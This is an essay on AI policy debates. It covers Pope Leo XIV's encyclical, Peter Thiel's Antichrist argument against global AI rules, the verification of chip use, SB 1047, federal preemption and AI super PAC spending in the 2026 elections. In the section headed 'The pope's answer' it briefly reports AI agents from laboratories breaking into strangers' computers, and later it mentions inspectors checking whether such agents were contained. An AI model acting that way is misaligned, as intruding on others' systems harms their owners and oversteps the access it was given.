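Finding the sites is the easiest part. Cottier and Bye did it with commercial satellite images, but their upper estimate of the number of chips was four times their lower one, and the images can't show what the chips are computing. Finding that out would require inspectors inside the buildings or tamper-proof meters on the chips, and each country would fear that the other was using them to steal secrets. Inspectors would also need access to the data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computers. As developers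 learn to train a given model with fewer chips, smaller sites would need monitoring too.

Arms control offers a good precedent and a bad one. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Large data centres are about as easy to spot as missile factories, but the work inside them is nearly as easy to disguise as laboratory work. In September the two governments agreed to a channel for reporting incidents. Neither can use it to verify what the other says, because each learns only what the other chooses to report, but it would let them compare those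 reports with what their own intelligence agencies find.

### The pope's answer

Leo replies to Thiel that the race itself is the danger, which is much of what he means by "disarming" AI. Events partly support him. The agents that broke into strangers' computers in the summer of 2026 came from American laboratories competing mainly with one another, and an American victory over China would not have prevented the break-ins.

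But Leo does not say in the encyclical what the United States should do if China refuses to stop. He asks for an international agreement but offers no way to check that the parties are keeping it. Hale objects that Thiel never disputed a sentence of the text. Thiel did not need to, because a government could agree with all of it and still be worse off if it alone acted on it.

Earlier Church teaching handled this problem better. Faggioli compares the Vatican's present position with its position after the Cuban missile crisis, when John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris* (1963). In it, John asked all sides to reduce their weapons simultaneously, under "an effective system of mutual control". In 1983 the American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, on strict conditions, while pressing for disarmament. Leo could similarly say that the United States need not pause AI development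 alone, but should seek a pause that both it and China can verify.

That would leave most of the pope's requests intact, because independent oversight and a way to challenge a model's decisions take little time away from research. His demand for human control over lethal decisions is a harder case, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that does not. The two weapons may differ by only a few lines of software, which no inspector would see.

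## The argument that global rules lead to world government

Besides saying that the encyclical helps China, Peter Thiel makes a broader objection to AI rules. He fears that trying to control a dangerous technology everywhere would create a government that nobody could escape or remove. Leo XIV has become more explicit in asking for international institutions to oversee AI.

### What Leo asks for

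In paragraph 64 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls for effective international institutions that respect the diversity of peoples. On 30 October 2026, he told a Vatican meeting of AI researchers and other experts that people already knew many of the right ethical principles for AI and now needed institutions to put them into practice (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He called this "perhaps" the most urgent challenge, but Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) omits the "perhaps". Leo wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

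He also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, because anyone they harmed would then face a "faceless entity" instead of a responsible person. He urged the states that will meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a ban.

The Pontifical Academy for Life held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had organised the call for a six-month pause in training. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. So the pope was asking for international institutions alongside people who want governments to slow AI down, the alliance Thiel worries about. But Leo did not name an institution or say whether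 such a body could inspect a laboratory or stop a model.

### The Antichrist and the restrainer

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who will rule the world shortly before Christ returns. According to Arc Magazine, the word first appears in letters attributed to the apostle John, written around the year 100. Christians came to identify him with the "man of sin" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Paul wrote that something was holding the man of sin back until his time came. This restrainer is called the *katechon*, from Paul's Greek, and Christians have often taken it to mean the Roman Empire or lawful government in general.

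In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a late 2025 essay in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe look to fiction for examples of how such a tyrant might take power. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the frightened Americans and Soviets set up a world government. Thiel and Wolfe prefer the Japanese comic *One Piece*, which begins eight centuries after a world government took power. That government has hidden the technology of an earlier age and forbids anyone to study that age.

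Thiel and Wolfe also give historical examples. A 1946 film, *One World or None*, presented Americans with a choice between worldwide control of atomic energy and death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, believed that lasting peace required world government. In 1963 President Kennedy spoke of an international system that could settle disputes and make it possible to abolish arms. Thiel and Wolfe restate the film's choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say a Christian should answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies.

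Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July 2026. It argues that Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, believed he was living in the end times. The evidence includes a letter in which the retired Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They also suggest that he saw a likeness to the Antichrist in his former colleague Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought peace between nations through dialogue between religions.

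Benedict and Thiel drew on a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted philanthropist who writes a bestseller about universal peace and prosperity, becomes ruler of the world, and ends war and hunger. He says that Christ brought the sword and that he will bring peace. He wins over most Christian leaders by offering each church something it values, but when an Orthodox elder asks him to acknowledge Christ, he cannot. Thiel takes the story to mean that people would welcome the worst tyrant because he seemed kind and kept them safe.

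Neither essay mentions Leo XIV, the katechon or campaigners for AI safety. Thiel connects these ideas to AI regulation in his lectures and interviews. Reason (2025) obtained recordings of four lectures in which he described a system like the Antichrist's that he fears will arise this century, without saying who would lead it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel regards people such as the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He claims that the treaties and moratoriums they ask for would give a future tyrant the machinery he needed, but he does not accuse them of meaning harm.

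### The argument without the theology

People who do not believe in an Antichrist can still take this argument seriously. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel agreed that the prophecy was valid "or at least useful". The secular version is that frightened people accept controls they would otherwise refuse, and if developers can move dangerous work abroad, only control in every country will stop it. An authority strong enough to control every country would have no rival to defeat it, and its victims would have nowhere to flee, so if it became tyrannical, it might last indefinitely.

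Scholars who study catastrophes had already discussed this danger. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a totalitarian world government could outlast the Soviet Union by centuries, partly because its subjects would have no freer and richer country to compare it with. His chapter appeared in a book co-edited by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI. Bostrom suggested in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if a technology let a few individuals destroy a city, civilisation might survive only by watching everyone all the time. He acknowledged that such surveillance could serve a tyrant.

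Suppose a global agency would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, but would have a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the agency is worth having, but it would not be if its chance of becoming a tyranny were 2 per cent. Whether such an agency is worth having therefore depends on what powers it would have and how easily countries could leave it, which Thiel and Wolfe do not discuss.

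### What earlier treaties became

Fear of nuclear war was intense and justified after 1945, so those years are a fair test of whether fear produces world government. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear work in every country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. A treaty banning nuclear tests except underground followed Kennedy's 1963 speech within two months. France and China stayed out of it, and the nuclear powers that signed it kept building bombs.

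Governments have since given some international bodies real but limited powers.

| Body or treaty | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council | It cannot punish anyone, and a country can leave the non-proliferation treaty at three months' notice |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Tighten limits on listed chemicals by a large majority, even for countries that voted against | National governments enforce the limits, and a country can leave |
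| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (1997) | Inspect chemical plants and verify that countries destroy their weapons | Members have never requested the surprise inspections that the treaty allows |
| UN Security Council rules on terrorism (2001) | Bind every member state, with no expiry date | Each of the five permanent members can veto a new rule |

None of these bodies has an army or can tax anyone, and none has grown into a government. Some have done a lot of good. By 2023, inspectors had watched member states destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But powerful countries have easily overridden or left such arrangements. In 2002 the United States forced out the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and in 2019 it left the missile treaty under which American inspectors had once monitored the factory at Votkinsk.

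The Montreal Protocol supports Thiel's argument better. In 2016 its members extended it beyond its original purpose of protecting the ozone layer, to cover chemicals that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. However, the extension binds only governments that ratify it.

The more serious case is the UN Security Council's action against terrorist financing. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every country to criminalise such financing and freeze the assets of people involved in it. Under a separate programme, it kept a list of people whose assets all countries had to freeze. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on that list for eleven years without a trial. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights by freezing his assets without showing him the evidence. The Security Council later created an ombudsperson to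 review such cases.

Kadi's treatment comes close to what Thiel describes, since frightened governments adopted a rule overnight and gave its targets no way to appeal. But a court outside the Council could still rule against how Europe had applied it, which would have been impossible under a true world government. Leo asked in October for a way to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy, which this system lacked. Any international body for AI should include one from the start.

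There is little sign that such a body will be created. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who now co-chairs the president's science council with David Sacks, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. An inspectorate without access to American laboratories would be unable to inspect most frontier AI development.

### The risk that nobody can stop a catastrophe

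So far, international inspectorates have failed mostly because they were too weak. North Korea joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1985, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported the violations to the Security Council, but this did not prevent the test. A similar failure with AI could do more damage, because people can copy a model in minutes but have to build each bomb separately.

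Keeping power divided among many countries protects people against a single tyrant, but it also creates more places where a disaster can start. Suppose 50 countries each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a global disaster with an AI model in a given year. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 40 per cent. With three such countries, it would be about 3 per cent. Thiel and Wolfe concede that anarchy is no better than tyranny and hope for a "narrow, third way", but they propose no institution that might provide it.

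The freedom people would lose under a global control depends partly on how much equipment the dangerous work needs. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, so nuclear inspectors do not have to search people's homes. Training a frontier model takes a data centre that satellites can see. Inspectors checking whether Larkspur had contained its agents would need to see its computers and records, but not watch its customers. But if a model able to design a pathogen could run on a laptop, only very broad surveillance could find every copy.

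Some campaigners want controls that reach much further than large data centres. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such a rule might cover thousands of universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to look for hidden chips. Thiel's warning is reasonable as an objection to that proposal. It is much weaker against a treaty on reporting accidents or inspecting the largest sites, although people who want stricter controls could use such a treaty as a first step.

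Waiting is therefore not necessarily safer for someone who fears tyranny. Governments that inspect large data centres now might learn enough to keep the most dangerous models from spreading. If they did nothing until a disaster, frightened voters might demand something closer to what Bostrom described, as they accepted secret surveillance after 2001.

### Rome and the replies from theologians

Thiel took his argument to Rome in March 2026, in a series of private lectures a short walk from the Vatican. *Peter Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Limbu, 2026) reports that the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association organised them and that guests learned only on the first morning that the venue was Palazzo Orsini Taverna. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the lectures were reportedly planned for the Angelicum, the Dominican university, but the Catholic universities first linked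 to the event later denied any official involvement.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI, responded with an essay called "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" (cited in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*). According to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026), Benanti also compared Thiel's plan to "theological regime change". In the July essay, Thiel wrote that a priest who had not attended the talks had publicly wondered whether to burn him, and he noted that the heresy was political, "against the liberal consensus".

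Thiel has a point here. A Catholic may reject liberalism without being a heretic, and showing that Thiel is illiberal would not show that a global regulator is safe. Benanti's other phrase is more useful because it concerns the purpose of the theology. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* similarly objects that the lectures turn an analysis of stagnation into a cosmic struggle in which anyone who slows technology down helps the Antichrist.

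The theologian Douglas Farrow gives the most detailed reply in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026). He argues that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is a false choice because, in the Bible, the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and is defeated there, so a Christian would have to answer "both". He also notes that Christians for many centuries associated the restrainer with rulers who punish wrongdoing. On that reading, a government inspector has a better claim to the role than an entrepreneur. To Farrow, Thiel and Wolfe seem to give the role to technology companies that move too fast for any world power to control, and he doubts that these companies have the moral discipline for it. He also finds it telling that Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus, given their interest in the Antichrist.

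Another objection draws on René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford and held that the Bible exposes the violence that societies use to keep order. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Girard's view cannot support a restrainer who keeps order by force.

Scholars also disagree about Thiel's use of Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Benedict thought he was living in the end times, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says Thiel misunderstands him. Faggioli objects that Thiel and Wolfe's essay treats theologians who work for peace between religions as "antichrist". This is a little unfair, since the essay mainly discusses one theologian. But if dialogue between religions is suspect, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Jewish and Muslim leaders signed, would be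 too.

Benedict is an awkward ally for someone who fears global authority. He wrote in his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* that the world urgently needed "a true world political authority" for purposes including managing the economy, bringing about disarmament and protecting the environment. He wanted law and subsidiarity to limit this authority, but also wanted it to have effective power. Thiel and Wolfe do not mention this passage. If calls for global institutions prepare the way for the Antichrist, that objection applies more strongly to Benedict than to Leo, who has made such calls less openly.

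Christians have also repeatedly misidentified the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe's list of past suspects includes Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt. These mistakes are a reason to judge a proposed agency by its powers rather than by how closely its supporters resemble a character in a story.

### Lonsdale's sympathetic reading

Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, thinks critics have been too quick to mock Thiel. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he treats the biblical figures as models for thinking about power that readers can use whether or not they take the prophecy literally. He quotes Thiel telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".

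Lonsdale's version of the theory is more balanced than the word "legionnaire" suggests. He thinks leaders should confront the dangers directly but resist the claim that only a single world regime can save people from them. He also warns that a restrainer can become the tyrant. The United States might hold back a world state for a time, but it would become one if it imposed a uniform order on everyone else.

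This warning creates a problem for Thiel, who also wants America to stay ahead of China. If AI becomes as powerful as he and his opponents both think possible, the country that wins the race could dominate every other country even without a treaty or a UN agency. A treaty between rivals that can inspect each other leaves at least two independent powers. Lonsdale's version of the argument is therefore compatible with limited agreements between countries, and it might even be a reason to prefer them to an outright American victory.

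### Whether the theory suits Thiel's investments

Lichtenberg objects that the Antichrist Thiel describes closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Palantir sells software that governments use for surveillance, and it benefits when few people can question how that software works. If voters came to regard regulators as servants of the Antichrist, Palantir and the AI companies in Founders Fund's portfolio would face fewer rules.

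However, regulation could also benefit Thiel, through Palantir and his stake in Anthropic. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was using Palantir software to help plan its inspections in Iran. An international inspectorate for AI would need similar tools and might buy them from Palantir.

Thiel's interest in the subject is also much older than his AI investments. Farrow says the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who revived the idea of the katechon and joined the Nazis in 1933. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. But people can sincerely hold beliefs that are convenient for them, and they tend to examine such beliefs less carefully. That may be why Thiel seems less troubled by a surveillance company working for national governments than by a treaty that would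 let foreigners inspect a data centre.

Thiel's interests are a reason to discount his judgement of how close the world is to tyranny, but not Caplan's argument about permanence or the history of the Security Council's list.

Lichtenberg objects, more convincingly, that the theology closes off debate. If critics say an AI agency would have too much power, a senator can narrow its powers, add a right of appeal or give it an expiry date. But if Thiel calls the senator an unwitting legionnaire of the Antichrist, no amendment can answer him, because the charge does not depend on what the bill says.

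## Investors in elections and legislatures

Thiel makes his case in lectures and essays. Other investors have lobbied a governor, worked in the White House and paid for election advertisements. They have had more success in stopping strict bills than in overriding existing state laws.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10^26 operations, as well as expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage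 from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, lobbied against the bill, as did the start-up incubator Y Combinator, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Its supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 current and former employees of AI laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made today's models possible. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm approval. Three of the largest companies fought the bill, which does not fit well with the idea that large companies seek regulation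 to protect themselves.

Several of the opponents' claims were wrong. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. An early version of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying deliberately, and legislators later removed the provision. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up a16z had backed, wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, but the requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled. OpenAI said the bill might drive companies out of California, but it would have covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based.

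The opponents had a better argument about open-weight models. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying a released model, the bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that the result would not cause a critical harm. Meta could not supervise everyone who downloaded its weights. Wiener called the bill "light-touch" because the big laboratories had already promised to test their models. That understated the change, since nobody could sue them for breaking those promises.

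Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic functions as well as to risky uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but leaves out the ban on unreasonably risky models, the yearly audits and the shutdown requirement, so the duties in SB 1047 probably troubled him more than its threshold.

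### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption would settle such disputes in every state at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes measures that do not affect the budget. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, briefly accepted a five-year version with exemptions, then opposed it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

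Republican leaders tried and failed that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. The order also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can, as can a court that finds the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

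In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws and create no new AI regulator. By early December Congress had enacted neither these recommendations nor June's bipartisan draft, and SB 53 remained in force.

### Sacks's post in the White House

In December 2024, Trump named Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, a post Sacks held from January 2025 until March 2026. Sacks could stay at Craft Ventures because he was a "special government employee", a status that allows temporary experts to work for the government for up to 130 days in a year and keep their outside jobs.

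Without ethics waivers, Sacks's work on AI policy could have been a crime. The government may grant a waiver after deciding that an official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. He received one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June. The public could not check the reasoning behind the waivers because the disclosures did not give the value of all the assets he had kept.

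In the December order, Trump asked Sacks for a draft preemption law. Sacks's firm had stakes in hundreds of companies that such a law might free from state rules. He would probably have given the same advice if he had owned nothing, since he opposes most regulation on principle. But the rule on conflicts of interest exists so that the public does not have to guess at an official's motives.

Sacks kept his influence after he left the post. He was only co-chairing an advisory council when he helped persuade Trump to weaken the 90-day review.

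### Leading the Future and Public First

In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with Sacks's position. Public First, a rival network founded months later, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

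Leading the Future gets most of its money from very few people. Its first-quarter filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists a single contribution of $25 million from a16z, attributed equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They had given the same amount in August 2025. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Together these gifts make up more than nine-tenths of the $80.8 million the network has reported, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings.

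The network claims to have raised much more. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network put the total, including affiliated groups, at over $140 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First's donors are harder to identify. By the end of September its Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million and its Republican arm $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* respectively. About 80 per cent of this came from Public First Action, another nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. That group said it had raised $80 million as of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be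 more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the network, which asks AI companies to be more open, for this secrecy.

Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action. It announced a $20 million gift in February (Anthropic 2026) and another in July, when it said that the group could not use either gift to influence elections (Anthropic 2026). That condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for public education frees other donors' money for election advertisements. Anthropic's employees also give to the network directly. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and about $2.2 million from his colleagues.

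| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Public First Action, whose donors are mostly secret; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million |
| Raised, from filings | $80.8 million | $29.1 million in its two party arms, by 30 September |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million, with affiliates | Over $80 million in the nonprofit |
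| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest target | Alex Bores, $8.2 million against | Alex Bores, $15.0 million for |

State elections attracted money too. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, describes this spending, including $65 million from Meta.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in June 2026. Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking him for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps immigration officials with deportations. But NOTUS reported that the network's own donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

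Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 per cent of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told both AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Bores's defeat therefore kept an opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress but did not gain the group an ally. The group may not have caused the defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite and was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

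### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the whole campaign, according to Sataua (*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). Most of it went to the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent had gone to contested races in the general election (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). White reported more losses than wins in those races (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026), but much of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million for one Senate race in Ohio.

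| Race | AI super PAC spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
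| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

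Democrats won six of these seven races, including some where AI money supported them and some where it opposed them. They won almost everywhere else too. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites an NBC projection of at least 258 House seats, which would be the party's largest total since 1993. Leading the Future spent half its money supporting Republicans, so many of its candidates would have lost even if nobody had cared about AI.

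Data centres did matter to some voters. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. But people who object to a data centre often worry about its noise or their electricity bills, and may have no opinion on whether Larkspur should have to publish its safety tests.

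Networks can also improve their record by choosing easy races. By early summer 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. Irwin noted in *What the first AI elections tell us* that the network was backing near-certain winners while Public First put money into closer contests. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won 91 per cent of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

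### Public opinion and religious lobbying

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In November Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found this to be true in all five. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

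Few people base their vote on AI, however. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Legislators risk little by ignoring the public on AI, so donors who care only about that issue can have more influence on it.

Answers about particular bills also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2024 a poll for a group that favours AI regulation found that 70 per cent of Californians supported SB 1047. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent support after telling people that the bill would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. The bill's $100 million threshold exempted nearly all such start-ups.

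Churches have lobbied on AI too, but much more quietly. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who support Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him opposing the creation of machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. In June the chairmen of several committees of the US bishops' conference sent Congress a letter on ethical principles for AI policy. Three weeks later the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state laws, but the governors' opposition and Blackburn's change of mind explain that vote better than the letter does. American tax law lets charities, including churches, lobby for bills within limits but bars them from campaigning for candidates, so the bishops could not have set up a super PAC to compete with Andreessen's.

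### How much influence the money bought

Political scientists have good reason to doubt that advertising changed many of the November results. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on whom people voted for. Persuasion is easier in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, and the AI networks spent most of their money there.

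Donors can also gain influence without changing an election result. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen subset that the people attending were donors. The offices that were told made a member of Congress or a senior aide available three to four times as often as the others. Donating to a candidate who is certain to win may therefore still be worthwhile. However, the experiment measured access, and a meeting does not always change a vote.

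Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If ten state legislators were considering AI bills and four dropped the idea after seeing $8 million spent against Bores, the network would have prevented four bills. The election results would show only Bores's loss, which might have happened anyway. The $15 million that Public First spent to support Bores sends the opposite signal, and nobody has measured which had more effect.

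A better test would compare the votes of legislators who received the money with those of similar colleagues who did not. The new Congress may make that comparison possible if it takes up preemption again. With 258 House seats, the Democrats would be 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal AI law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes until he leaves office in January 2029.

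In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to spend as much against two more politicians who wrote AI laws as it spent against Bores.
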